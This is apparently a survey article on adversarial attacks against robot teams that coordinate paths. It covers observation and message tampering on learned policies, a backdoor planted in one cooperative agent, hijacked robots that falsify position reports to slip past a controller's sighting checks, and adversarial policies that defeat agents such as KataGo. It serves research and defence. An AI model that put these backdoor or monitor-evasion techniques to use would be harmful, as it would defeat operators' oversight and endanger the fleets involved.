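# Adversarial attacks on robot teams that learn to coordinate and find paths

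## How robot teams find their way, and where an attacker can interfere

An adversarial attack on a robot team is deliberate interference with what one or more of the robots perceive, receive or do, meant to make the team fail at its task. The robots share a space, like carts on a warehouse floor, cars at a junction or drones in one airspace. Each robot has its own destination, and most of the difficulty comes from the other robots, since a cell that is free now may be occupied two steps later. A central computer can plan all the routes together. Many research groups now train a neural network instead, put a copy on each robot and let the robots choose their own steps. Both approaches rely on every robot behaving roughly as the planner or the training led the others to expect, and an attacker can make a robot behave differently.

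### The path finding problem

Researchers call the routing problem multi-agent path finding (MAPF). An agent is anything that moves and chooses, such as a robot, a vehicle or a video game character. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) gave the definition that later work mostly follows. The input is a graph, with a start vertex and a target vertex for each agent. On a floor divided into squares, every free square is a vertex, and an edge joins two free squares that share a side. At each time step, an agent either waits or moves to an adjacent vertex. A solution gives each agent a plan that ends at its target, with no conflict between any two plans.

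Robots A and B occupy cells A(x) and B(x) after x steps. They have a vertex conflict if A(x) = B(x) for some x, which means they are in the same cell at the same time. They have a swapping conflict if A(x+1) = B(x) and B(x+1) = A(x) for some x, which means they trade places and would have to drive through each other. Most search-based planners forbid both conflicts but let a robot move into a cell that another robot is leaving in the same step. A robot usually stays on its target after arriving, where it becomes an obstacle for the others.

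Planners compare solutions by makespan, the number of steps until the last robot arrives, or by sum of costs, the total of all the robots' arrival times. One variant sets a deadline and counts the robots that arrive before it. A "lifelong" version, modelled on warehouses, gives each robot a new target whenever it reaches the old one.

### Planning from the centre

The most direct centralized method treats the whole team as one large agent and searches over joint moves. With ten robots and five possible actions each, there are nearly ten million joint moves to consider at every step. *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding* (Sharon, Stern and colleagues, 2015) avoids this with a search on two levels. The lower level finds the shortest path for each robot alone, counting waits as steps. The upper level looks for conflicts among those paths. If two robots would meet in cell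 v at time t, it creates two branches, one forbidding the first robot from being in v at t and the other forbidding the second. In each branch it replans only the robot with the new prohibition, and it always continues from the branch with the fewest total steps until it reaches one without conflicts. The two branches together keep every valid solution, so the first conflict-free result also has the fewest total steps. In the paper's example, two mice each have a three-step path to a piece of cheese, and both paths cross the same cell at step 2. One mouse waits a step, which raises the total from 6 steps to 7.

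A central planner needs the position and target of every robot, and a working link to each one. Gielis, Shankar and Prorok (2022), in *A Critical Review of Communications in Multi-Robot Systems*, note that the computing unit can find optimal joint paths only with full information about the system. Central planning is also limited by computing time. Optimal MAPF is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed can grow steeply with the size of the team, while a robot that stalls or meets an unexpected pallet needs a new path at once. Some places also have no dependable network. Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2022), in *POGEMA*, mention mines, nuclear plants and disaster areas, and describe the problem there as partially observable MAPF, in which there is no controller and each robot knows only what is near it.

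### Learning to act on a local view

Under partial observation, each robot chooses its actions as it moves instead of following a path computed in advance. It chooses them with a policy, a rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action. In the work covered below, the policy is nearly always a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains this network by trial and error. The robot acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each step, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make actions followed by a high total reward more probable. The total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, counts later rewards for less. With γ = 0.95, a common setting, a reward twenty steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

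Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in this way to maximise a common reward. The training platform POGEMA offers one such reward, the number of goals reached in a step divided by the number of agents. If two of eight robots reach their goals in the same step, all eight receive 0.25. A robot that made way for others receives the same reward as one that blocked them, so the algorithm has to work out how much each robot contributed.

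Most algorithms ease that task by using the full map and every robot's position and goal during training, although each robot later acts only on its own observations. VDN, one such algorithm, adds up the robots' individual estimates of how good their actions are and uses the sum as the team's estimate. QMIX combines the estimates through another network, which is constrained so that a rise in one robot's estimate never lowers the team's. With either algorithm, each robot can later choose the action it rates highest on its own, and these choices should together make the best joint action, but only as long as each robot's estimate is based on accurate observations.

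*PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) brought this kind of decentralised learning to MAPF, and much of the later work followed its pattern. Its robots have a shared policy, meaning that each robot runs a copy of the same network and acts on its own local view. The view is a window of 10 by 10 cells, represented as four grids that mark the obstacles, the other robots, those robots' goals, and the robot's own goal if it is inside the window. Each robot also receives the direction and distance to its goal, but the robots don't send each other messages.

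The researchers' main problem in training was that robots acted selfishly. A robot that had reached its goal stayed there even when it blocked a passage and kept the whole team from finishing. A joint reward for robots in the same field of view made no noticeable difference, but three other measures helped. A robot resting on its goal received a penalty if its presence lengthened another robot's path by more than ten steps. In half of the training episodes, the network copied the moves of a central planner that knew the whole map. The researchers also used small, cluttered maps more often than random selection would have, so that the robots met each other more. Removing any one of these measures led to a worse policy.

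The trained network scales well when the robots have room. It trained with eight robots at a time but guided up to 1,024 on an obstacle-free map of 160 by 160 cells, with almost no failures. On a small map dense with obstacles, it began to struggle beyond eight robots, while the central planner it had learned to imitate could still handle 64. Sartoretti and colleagues also ran the policy in a mock-up of a factory, with two physical robots and two, later three, simulated ones. *PRIMAL3* (2026) continues this line of work and draws on LaCAM3, a recent central planner.

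Much of this work now uses a simulator called POGEMA (Partially Observable Grid Environment for Multiple Agents). Each robot receives three square grids centred on itself, which mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. The grids usually extend five cells in each direction, so they measure 11 by 11. Unlike PRIMAL's, the standard view omits the other robots' goals. All robots choose their moves at once, and a robot stays where it is if it chooses a wall or the same cell as another robot. Because the simulator prevents all collisions, a successful attack in POGEMA results in robots failing to reach their goals.

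The way the platform counts arrivals also matters. The individual success rate is the share of robots that reach their goals, whereas the cooperative success rate gives an episode 1 if every robot arrives and 0 otherwise. If two of 32 robots get stuck, the individual rate is 94% and the cooperative rate is zero. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) later compared twelve methods and found that central planners still scored best on overall performance, cooperation and unfamiliar maps. On the basic MAPF task, general-purpose learning algorithms such as QMIX and VDN did much worse than methods built for path finding. A learned policy may therefore succeed so rarely on a hard map that an attack can lower its success rate only slightly.

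Robots in some teams also learn to exchange messages. A graph neural network treats the robots as nodes and the radio links between them as edges. Each robot's network turns its observation into a short list of numbers and transmits the list to the robots in range. The receiver combines the lists it gets, often by a weighted sum, merges the result with its own list and passes it through another learned layer. After two such rounds, a robot's numbers include information from robots two links away, and a final layer turns them into an action. The numbers get their meaning only from training, so a person who intercepts a message cannot simply read it. Zhou and Tokekar (2021) report in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Planning in Uncertain and Adversarial Environments* that strategies learned this way on small teams carry over to larger ones. They also warn that learned coordination has proved vulnerable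 to attack.

### How a team fails

An observer on the floor would notice an attack as one of a few kinds of trouble:

- In a collision, two robots enter one cell or try to pass through each other.
- In a deadlock, robots stand still because each needs a cell that another one holds.
- In endless mutual avoidance, robots keep moving, but each sidestep meets a matching sidestep and nobody gets past.
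- A misled robot travels without trouble to the wrong place.
- A missed deadline means that time runs out while robots are still short of their goals, whatever held them up.

Robots that plan separately can block one another even without an attacker. Skrynnik and colleagues tested a simple method in which every robot replans its own shortest path at each step and treats the others as fixed obstacles. On maps of 32 by 32 cells with 64 robots, it solved none of the test cases. The success rate rose to 62% when the researchers added a rule that a robot moving back and forth between the same cells waits, with a probability of one half, instead of moving. An attacker therefore only has to bring such robots into a position that their normal planning rules cannot resolve.

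In a simple example, two robots need to travel in opposite directions through a corridor one cell wide. The corridor is cells 1 to 4 of a row numbered 0 to 6. The other cells are in rooms at either end, where a robot can step sideways out of the row. Robot A has just entered the corridor at cell 1, and its goal is cell 6. Robot B is at cell 5, and its goal is cell 0. B should step aside so that A can leave the corridor, reaching cell 5 on step 4 and its goal on step 5. B then returns to cell 5 on step 6 and reaches its goal on step 11.

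Now suppose B takes a single wrong step, into cell 4, while A moves to cell 2. On step 2, both robots choose cell 3, the only cell between them. Under POGEMA's usual rule, neither gets it. Nothing has moved, so both robots have the same observations as before, and a deterministic policy without memory will repeat the same choices until the episode ends. POGEMA also has a rule that gives the contested cell to one of the robots. If A gets it, A is in cell 3 and B is in cell 4. Each needs the other's cell, but exchanging them would be a swapping conflict. If both robots instead back out when they meet, each then finds the corridor free and enters it again.

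Other robots make the blockage worse. A third robot stops behind A, and a fourth stops behind B. A cannot retreat until the third robot does, nor B until the fourth does, though neither newcomer has made a mistake. The whole group misses its deadline of eleven steps.

The wrong step alone would not have delayed A. If B goes straight back to cell 5 on step 2 and steps aside on step 3, A keeps moving and comes out on time, on step 4. All the damage comes from B's failure to reverse. Some training methods make that failure more likely. To stop robots from oscillating, Sartoretti and colleagues barred them during training from returning to the cell they had just left. Under that rule, B would have had to wait a step before backing out. A robot alone in the corridor would not have needed to reverse and would have driven on.

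### Where an attacker gets in

An attacker could cause B's wrong step in several ways, which require very different levels of access. A threat model states what the attacker can see, change and know, and what it wants. A white-box attack uses the parameters of the victim's network, while a black-box attack works without them.

In a centrally planned fleet, an attacker can exploit the plan without breaking into the planner. If B's planned path has it wait outside the corridor, an attacker who has taken over B's controller can drive it in anyway. This attack requires control of one robot, and it works better if the attacker knows something about the paths that the planner gave the others.

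With a learned policy, the attacker can change B's observation without touching its controller, for example by weakening the mark that represents A in the grid that B's network receives. B then enters a corridor that appears empty in its input, though nothing in the world has changed. The attacker needs access to the sensor or to the software between the sensor and the network. Finding a small change that does the most harm usually also requires the policy's parameters, or a substitute network that behaves like the victim. Parameters are easier to get when the robots share a policy, because an attacker who extracts them from one stolen robot has them for the entire team. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) attacked a policy trained on POGEMA by changing its observations.

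Where robots exchange messages, the attacker can send B a message whose numbers B's network treats as a sign that the way is clear. To do this, the attacker needs a transmitter that the team accepts as a member, or a position between sender and receiver from which to alter the traffic. The same channel may also carry plain position reports, which the attacker can falsify to misstate where A is. Research on communication faults predates learned policies. In the survey by Zhou and Tokekar, sixteen of the tabulated works on resilient teams deal with forged or false signals and four with denial of service, such as a blocked camera. Most of the sixteen concern robots that hold a formation or estimate a shared quantity. In those tasks an engineer wrote the rules and knows what a sensible message looks like, but there is no such standard for checking a learned message.

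Attacking through a robot's physical movements can require the least access. An outsider may drive their own robot near B in a way that makes B turn into the corridor. They need no access to the team's hardware, software or radio, although they will usually have practised against B's policy, or a copy of it, in a simulator. An attacker who controls a compromised robot, which the others still treat as a teammate, is in a stronger position. If B is compromised, the attacker can make it enter the corridor and stay there.

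An attacker can interfere through the training data, before the robots are deployed. The usual aim is to plant a backdoor, so that the policy behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears, and then acts for the attacker. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) separates attackers who tamper with the training process from those who can only poison the data that go into it. A survey of earlier work in *BehaviorGuard* (2026) lists three backdoor attacks on cooperative teams. The most recent, *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), needs a backdoor in only one agent, which the attacker retrains while leaving the rest of a trained team unchanged. In 5% of the training episodes, an enemy unit performs the trigger, a short, fixed series of moves near the agent. For the next twenty steps, the agent earns reward for pushing its teammates towards situations in which the team had done badly,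 and for making them depart from the actions they would otherwise have chosen. In a StarCraft battle with eight agents trained by QMIX, the clean team won 96.8% of its games. The team with the backdoor won 93.5% without the trigger and 4.6% with it. The agent left the fight but stayed within its teammates' sight, and some of them followed it into bad positions. Two standard detection methods, tested on a team trained with VDN, could not tell the poisoned samples from clean ones. The attack assumes a great deal of access, since the attacker can rewrite rewards as well as observations, and it was tested in StarCraft and a pursuit game, not on physical robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies a physical mobile robot and an attacker who can alter only a small share of the camera images used in training, but that robot works alone, so the study does not show whether a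 backdoor could mislead teammates.

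## Hijacked robots in centrally planned fleets, 2014 to 2025

The first researchers to add an adversary to path finding had no learned policies to attack and worked with paths from a central planner. Their adversaries were at first open opponents. Hijacked robots that pass for teammates first appeared in the literature in 2019.

### Opponents in the open

In adversarial cooperative path finding, two teams of agents move on the same graph, and each tries to reach its own targets before the other team does. A planner for one team needs a response to every move the other team might make, so it cannot fix its paths in advance. Ivanova and Surynek (2014), in *Adversarial Cooperative Path-Finding*, proved that this planning problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They also showed that exponential time is enough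 to solve it.

They then ran a tournament between several planning methods. Greedy methods choose the move that looks best at the moment. Minimax methods choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and Monte Carlo tree search evaluates a move by simulating many possible continuations. The greedy methods won surprisingly often, while Monte Carlo tree search did rather poorly.

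An agent in this game can do harm by standing still, since no opponent can push it out of its vertex. *Area Protection in Adversarial Path-Finding Scenarios with Multiple Mobile Agents on Graphs* (Ivanová and Surynek, 2017) presents a second problem based on this rule, in which attackers try to reach targets inside an area and defenders try to stop them by occupying vertices. The most interesting defence strategy simulates the attackers' routes, finds the bottlenecks they use most, and posts defenders there. It often held the area even when the attackers greatly outnumbered the defenders. A saboteur in a warehouse has a similar advantage, since one robot in a narrow passage can hold up many others.

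In *Mobile Agents Rendezvous in spite of a Malicious Agent*, Das, Luccio and Markou (2014) studied several honest agents that start at different nodes of a network and try to gather at one node, while a malicious agent tries to keep them apart by blocking their way. The malicious agent can move arbitrarily fast, always sees where everyone is, and knows the rule by which the honest agents choose their moves. However, it cannot enter a node that an honest agent occupies or get past an honest agent on a link. The honest agents know neither the map nor how many of them there are, and they can communicate only when they meet.

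Whether the honest agents can gather depends largely on the empty space between them. If every route between two honest agents passes through a connected group of empty nodes, a malicious agent that starts inside the group can always get to the node that an honest agent is about to enter, and the honest agents never meet. Das and colleagues proved that this holds even if the honest agents have unlimited memory, distinct identities and a full view of everyone's position.

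A ring has no such group of nodes, because an agent that finds one way round blocked can go the other way. The difficulty on a ring is symmetry, since identical agents that all move alike stay the same distance apart forever. The researchers therefore added one node that the agents can recognise. With this node, the agents can gather from any starting position if they agree on which way is clockwise. If they do not agree, only an odd number of agents can gather. On a grid with agreed directions, agents that start in a connected block without holes can gather if and only if they can detect the occupied nodes within two steps.

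In all three problems, each side knows who its opponent is. Das and colleagues note that their agents never have to work out which of them is malicious. However, an operator whose own robot has been hijacked may not know that there is an opponent.

### How much damage one robot can do

In *Measuring the Vulnerability of a Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solution* (2019), Yoeli, Stern and Atzmon studied an attacker who takes control of one agent to disrupt a plan that a multi-agent pathfinding (MAPF) solver has already produced. They measured the plan's vulnerability by the most damage this agent could do by leaving its path. To compute this, they represented the agent's options as a graph search problem and solved it with A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising partial solutions first.

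With such a measure, an operator can compare plans that look equally good. For example, two plans may finish at the same time, but one may send most of the fleet through a doorway that a hijacked robot can reach first. Yoeli and colleagues added a very simple method for choosing a plan robust to the worst deviation, and demonstrated both algorithms in simulation on standard MAPF problems.

Their attacker wants to cause disruption and does not need to hide. A robot parked in a doorway will hold up its teammates, but the operator will eventually go and look at it, so an attacker who wants to get the robot to a particular place has to be more careful.

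### The physical masquerade attack

In a centrally planned fleet, each robot reports its position as it moves, and the controller compares these reports with the plan. An attacker who has taken over a robot's software can falsify its reports. In *Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks*, Wardega, Tron and Li (2019) described how such a robot could leave its path, drive into an area closed to robots, and return to its path later, while reporting normal progress throughout. They called this a physical masquerade attack and, in later work, a plan-deviation attack.

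The attacker in this model fully controls one robot but cannot make it move in ways it could not move before. It also knows every other robot's planned path and sensor range. In a poster on the same work, Wardega, Tron and Li explain that a fleet may well share the whole plan because robots that know each other's routes can avoid collisions more easily. A defence that holds against this attacker also holds against a weaker one that knows only its own robot's route.

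The proposed defence uses the cameras and other sensors that the robots already carry. A compromised robot can report a false position, but honest robots nearby can still see where it is. The controller can work out from the plan which robots should see each other at each step and check their reports against this schedule. If a robot fails to see an expected teammate, or sees one that should be elsewhere, the controller detects a problem.

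The attacker therefore needs a path that leaves the schedule of sightings intact. Let xᵢ(t) be the planned position of robot i at step t, and let y(t) be the actual position of the compromised robot i*. The path y must start where robot i* starts, use only permitted moves, enter the closed area at some step, and never run into another robot. At every step t, each other robot j must also see robot i* at y(t) exactly when it would have seen robot i* at its planned position. The plan is attack-proof if no robot has a path that meets all these conditions.

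On a grid, this is a matter of counting steps. Suppose one teammate is due to see the compromised robot in one cell on step 4, and another is due to see it in a second cell on step 12. The closed area is three moves from the first cell and four from the second. The detour takes seven moves and the robot has eight, so it can visit the area with one move to spare, provided nobody sees it on the way. If the planner moves the second sighting up to step 10, the robot has only six moves and cannot visit the closed area without missing that sighting.

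Ordinary planners do not schedule such meetings. Wardega and colleagues generated 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells for each team size from three to eleven robots, with robots that could see only adjacent cells. Between 89% and 98% of the plans were vulnerable to attack, depending on team size. They then tested larger maps with obstacles, from 10 by 10 cells with four robots to 80 by 80 cells with seven. ECBS, a standard planner that is faster than the related conflict-based search but accepts somewhat longer paths, produced plans of which 94% to 100% were vulnerable. For robots that move freely instead of from cell to cell, 117 of 120 plans for teams of two to six were vulnerable.

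These figures depend on how often the robots come near each other. A few robots on a large map spend most of their time unobserved, while crowded plans with many near-collisions were safer. The largest case, seven robots on 6,400 cells, is much less crowded than a busy warehouse.

### What planned sightings cost

To find an attack-proof plan, a computer has to find a set of paths and show that no attack on them exists. Wardega and colleagues wrote this as a single logical formula, ∃x ∀y (IsPlan(x) ∧ ¬Attacks(y, x)), which means that there is a valid plan x such that no path y is a successful attack on it. They used 50 maps of each kind and gave a general-purpose solver two hours for each map. They also allowed the robots five steps more than the original deadline, since security may require detours.

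| Map | Robots | Obstacles | Ordinary plan already safe | Attack-proof plan found | Time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 2 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 16 | 31 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 34 |
| 15 × 15 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 43 |

The method nearly always succeeded with two robots on a tiny map, but with five robots on a map of 15 by 15 cells, it ran out of time in 43 of 50 cases. A timeout does not show whether a secure plan exists, and some maps may have none.

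Wardega and colleagues observed that robots with goals in different rooms have to travel together for long distances, because each needs the other as a witness. They did not measure how much longer the secure paths were and left that question to later work.

In *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning*, Yang and Tron (2024) planned for robots that move freely and replaced step counting with a geometric test. Suppose a robot with top speed v is seen by teammates at point q₁ at time t₁ and next at point q₂ at time t₂. In between, it can reach a point q only if the distance from q₁ to q plus the distance from q to q₂ is no more than v(t₂ − t₁). The points that meet this condition fill an ellipse with foci q₁ and q₂. If none of the ellipses along a robot's path touches a forbidden area, the robot cannot enter one without missing a sighting. The test ignores obstacles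 that would slow the robot down, so it may reject a safe plan but will not accept an unsafe one.

For instance, at their speed limit of half a metre per time step, a robot sighted at two points 4 metres and 12 steps apart can drive 6 metres between them, so it can stray about 2.2 metres to the side at the midpoint. A third sighting halfway along, on step 6, limits it to about 1.1 metres. The robot could therefore reach a forbidden area 2 metres from the path with two sightings but not with three.

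Yang and Tron tried the method on three robots that had to map a 10-by-10-metre area with one obstacle and two forbidden zones. No secure plan existed until they added a checkpoint, such as a fixed security camera, and sent the third robot past it on step 8. The resulting plan was secure, but the robots had to stay so close to their appointments that none of them explored the top left corner.

The researchers add robots so that a small group, instead of a single robot, travels along each route. At least one member stays on the best path for the task, while spare members cross over to other groups when a robot has to be seen. An optimisation program looks for the smallest number of spare robots needed to make all the required sightings. The fleet needs more robots under this scheme, but it no longer has to leave areas unexplored for the sake of security.

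Unexpected tasks also disrupt such a timetable. In *Distributed Online Task Assignment via Inexact ADMM for unplanned online tasks* (2025), the planner uses the same test but lets a robot leave its group for a new task. The robot must then rejoin at a set time and place, where a teammate checks on it.

### Announcing only the next few steps

The 2019 defence was also limited because it assumed a single compromised robot and had to build the whole plan around security. *HoLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) kept the sightings but let an ordinary planner choose the paths. It also withheld information through "horizon-limiting announcements" (HoLA), in which the controller tells the robots only the next part of the plan.

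Their definition of the attack compares the planned paths, x, with the paths the robots actually take, x̃. In a deviation by robot i between steps s and f, robot i is away from its planned position at every step strictly between s and f and back on plan at step f, while every other robot follows its plan throughout. The deviation is a forbidden plan-deviation attack if, at some step between s and f, robot i is in a cell that is out of bounds at that step. These cells can change over time, for example when a person walks across the floor.

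Several robots may be compromised. Each knows everything the controller has announced about all the robots' paths but doesn't know which others are compromised, and they cannot coordinate their attacks. Wardega and colleagues justify these limits by noting that the controller monitors ordinary messages and that other transmissions in the area would be noticed. Each compromised robot therefore has to treat every other robot as a possible honest witness.

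A stealthy attacker, in their sense, deviates only when it is certain to go undetected. If it knows the next thirty steps of everyone's path, it only has to find a way to the forbidden area and back while nobody is near. If it knows only the next three steps, it has to consider every way the others might continue. Suppose the robot has found a detour lasting from step 1 to step 5, and the announcement does not settle where a teammate will go on step 3. If the teammate turns north, it will see the robot in the wrong place. The teammate may be due to turn south, but the attacker cannot know that, so the robot stays on its path. By the time the next announcement shows that the way was clear, the robot has moved on and may have missed its chance.

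An announcement is horizon-limiting if, for every robot and every forbidden deviation, the announced plan has at least one continuation in which the other robots' reports would expose the deviation. Wardega and colleagues proved that a stealthy attacker never attacks when the controller announces its plan in this way.

To check an announcement, the controller treats each robot in turn as the suspect. It assumes that the others follow their announced paths and, after these end, could be in any cell they have had time to reach. It then finds the earliest step at which one of them might see the suspect, and searches for a detour that enters the forbidden area, avoids every cell that another robot might have in view, and ends where the suspect should be at that step. If it finds one, the controller shortens the announcement and tries again. The method never approves an unsafe announcement but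 may reject a safe one. It is much faster than the 2019 solver because it does not have to list all the valid plans.

The experiments used 100 standard test problems on grids of 32 by 32 cells, with about 200 obstacles and between 10 and 100 robots. Robots saw only adjacent cells. When the controller announced one step at a time, the shortest possible announcement, the check approved about 98% of the scenarios. The proof gave no guarantee for the other 2% or so. With longer announcements, the approved share fell to about 90% overall and to about 70% for teams of ten, but it never dropped below 95% for teams of more than 70.

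The check's approval rate depended on how long a robot could go unseen. It approved every scenario in which teammates saw the suspect at least once every ten steps, but only 81% of scenarios for the robots that went unseen longest.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker is cautious. A stealthy attacker gives up a detour if any possible continuation, however unlikely, would expose it. Wardega and colleagues therefore also simulated a bold attacker, which heads for the forbidden cell and matches the sightings as well as it can, but accepts the risk of exposure. Almost every intrusion went unnoticed when the controller relied on the robots' own position reports and announced the whole plan. When the controller used sightings and limited its announcements, it missed 22% of the intrusions in a team of 100 robots, and more in smaller teams.

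Secrecy and sightings both contributed to this result. With announcements of a single step, the controller missed 80% of the intrusions if it had only position reports, and 16% if it also had sightings. With announcements of more than 25 steps, these figures approached 94% and 64%. Sightings also made it harder for the attacker to reach the forbidden cell, lowering its success rate from about 46% to 33%. Long gaps between sightings again helped the attacker. It succeeded less than 10% of the time when no gap was longer than 15 steps, and about 70% of the time when the longest gap was 40.

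The check took 48 seconds on average for ten robots and a little over two minutes for a hundred, and never more than six minutes. Since the controller can check each robot separately, eight processor cores would reduce the longest case to about 45 seconds, comparable to the minute the planner itself sometimes needed. Short announcements have another drawback, which the researchers mention but did not measure. A robot that knows only its next step has to wait if the network is slow, and the whole fleet may take longer to finish. One scheme, designed to keep robots moving despite delays, announced about 13 steps ahead on average. With that scheme, the controller missed about 37% of the bold attacker's intrusions.

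None of these papers reports a real case of someone hijacking a fleet robot and driving it off its path while falsifying its position reports. Wardega, Tron and Li cite security flaws in industrial robot arms and attacks on blast furnaces and nuclear plants. These examples show that people attack industrial machinery, but not that they have used this method. The evidence for the method comes from computed plans and simulations. Robots that stop when they should be moving are a more ordinary problem, which an attacker could also cause.

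### When the adversary chooses the breakdowns

*When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary that can make robots miss turns. The adversary chooses which robots stall and when, up to a total of k lost turns, which can all fall on one robot or be spread over several. After stalling, a robot continues along its original path, later than planned.

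Delaying one robot by a single turn can make a plan impossible to complete if the other robots carry on as though nothing had happened. For example, suppose a two-turn plan has robot A enter a cell on turn 1 and leave it on turn 2, just as robot B arrives. The cell is B's goal and the only way to A's goal. If the adversary stalls A on turn 1, both robots try to enter the cell on turn 2. In this model the adversary also settles such ties, and it lets B in. B then stays there for good, so A can never reach its goal.

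In a larger example, a delay of one turn makes three robots arrive late at the crossings ahead, where they wait again for other traffic, so the plan takes 11 turns instead of 9. Fioravantes and colleagues show that in longer versions of this layout, one lost turn can cause a delay of any chosen length.

A controller might try to save the schedule by telling some of the other robots to wait. According to the paper's hardness theorem, if one robot has missed one turn in a schedule of length ℓ, it is NP-hard to decide whether extra waits can still get every robot to its destination within ℓ turns. This is true even on a planar graph, one that can be drawn without crossing edges, in which no vertex has more than ten neighbours. The proof converts a standard logic puzzle into a robot scheduling problem. Each true-or-false variable is represented by two robots, exactly one of which has to wait,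 and the waits keep the schedule on time only if the corresponding choices solve the puzzle.

The operator can avoid this difficulty by accepting a small delay. In the first of two protocols, Check Before Moving, each robot checks the next cell on its path before entering. If a delayed robot is still there or about to enter, a robot that is on time gives way and then counts as delayed too. Delayed robots follow the original schedule exactly one turn late, so they cannot collide with each other, because they would not have collided in the original. The paper proves that if the adversary forces one lost turn, every robot arrives within ℓ + 1 turns. No protocol can guarantee fewer, since the stalled robot may have needed all ℓ turns to reach its goal.

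Extending this protocol to handle k lost turns would require each robot to know the state of the others up to k cells away, which Fioravantes and colleagues consider unrealistic. Their second protocol, Check Counter Before Moving, puts a counter on every cell. Each robot knows from the schedule how many robots should have visited a cell before it, and it enters only when the count is right and the cell is free. In the example with A and B, B finds that no robot has passed through its goal cell yet, so it waits for A, and both arrive within three turns. The protocol keeps the robots in their planned order at every cell, and Fioravantes and colleagues prove that k lost turns then delay the whole schedule by at most k turns.

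Both guarantees assume that a robot may stall but otherwise follows the protocol. An attacker with full control of a robot could leave it standing in a passage, and the bound of k extra turns would grow for as long as it stood there. The attacker could also send the robot into cells off its path, which would corrupt the counts its teammates rely on.

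## Misleading a learned policy by moving near it, 2019 to 2025

An attacker who cannot hijack any robot in a fleet may still be able to send their own robot onto the same floor. If the fleet uses learned policies, those policies observe the outside robot's movements. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that such movements alone can make a well-trained policy fail. They call a way of moving that an attacker has learned for this purpose an adversarial policy.

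Earlier attacks on learned policies mostly changed the victim's input directly, for example by adding noise to a camera image. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, points out that attackers rarely have such access. Another driver can affect what a self-driving car's camera records only by acting in front of it, and cannot alter chosen pixels or make a building disappear. An adversarial policy misleads the victim through the attacker's actions, so everything the victim observes is real.

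### Simulated humanoids

The experiments used games between two simulated robots, most with human-like bodies. The games are zero-sum, so one player's win is the other's loss. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, a player wins if it is still standing when the other falls. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

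The victims were policies that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which a policy practises against earlier versions of its opponent. This method should make a policy hard to beat, because it approximates a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, a player at equilibrium is guaranteed at least a certain average result against any opponent. For example, someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average, whatever the opponent plays. If an attacker can push a victim below the result that equilibrium guarantees, the victim's training did not reach equilibrium.

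Gleave and colleagues kept the victim's policy fixed while the attacker learned. They argue that this is realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. Fixing the policy also lets the attacker treat the victim as part of the environment. If T(s, a, v) gives the probabilities of the next state when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v in state s, and the victim draws v from its policy π(· | s), then the attacker faces an environment with dynamics T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), v ~ π(· | s). An ordinary single-agent learning algorithm can then search for the actions that maximise the attacker's total reward. The attack is black-box, since it needs only the victim's actions.

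At the end of each game, the attacker received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims, and this took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker won 47% of its games against the runner, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground for the whole game, and the runner fell over without being touched. Falling loses the game in Sumo Humans, so the attacker there learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did.

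To test whether the runner would fail against anything unfamiliar, the researchers tried opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests. In Kick and Defend they won between 30% and 50%, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the attacker's success there.

In the most informative test, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing only the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

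### Training against the attacker

Masking does not work as a permanent defence, because a player usually needs to see its opponent. Gleave and colleagues instead trained the victim further against its attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. A victim that trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. A victim that split its training games equally between the two kept most of its skill, although the ordinary blocker's win rate against it rose from just under half to 57%.

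The researchers then trained new attackers against the improved victims. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, so the extra training protected the victims only against the attacker they had practised with. Unlike the first attacker, the new ones won by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave takes this as a sign that the improved victims were harder to confuse, which forced the attackers to interfere physically.

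Repeatedly training against new attackers has not solved the problem even in Go, which involves no physical movement. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The attackers played Go poorly but led KataGo into serious blunders, and versions of KataGo trained to resist them remained vulnerable. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found variants of the same strategy.

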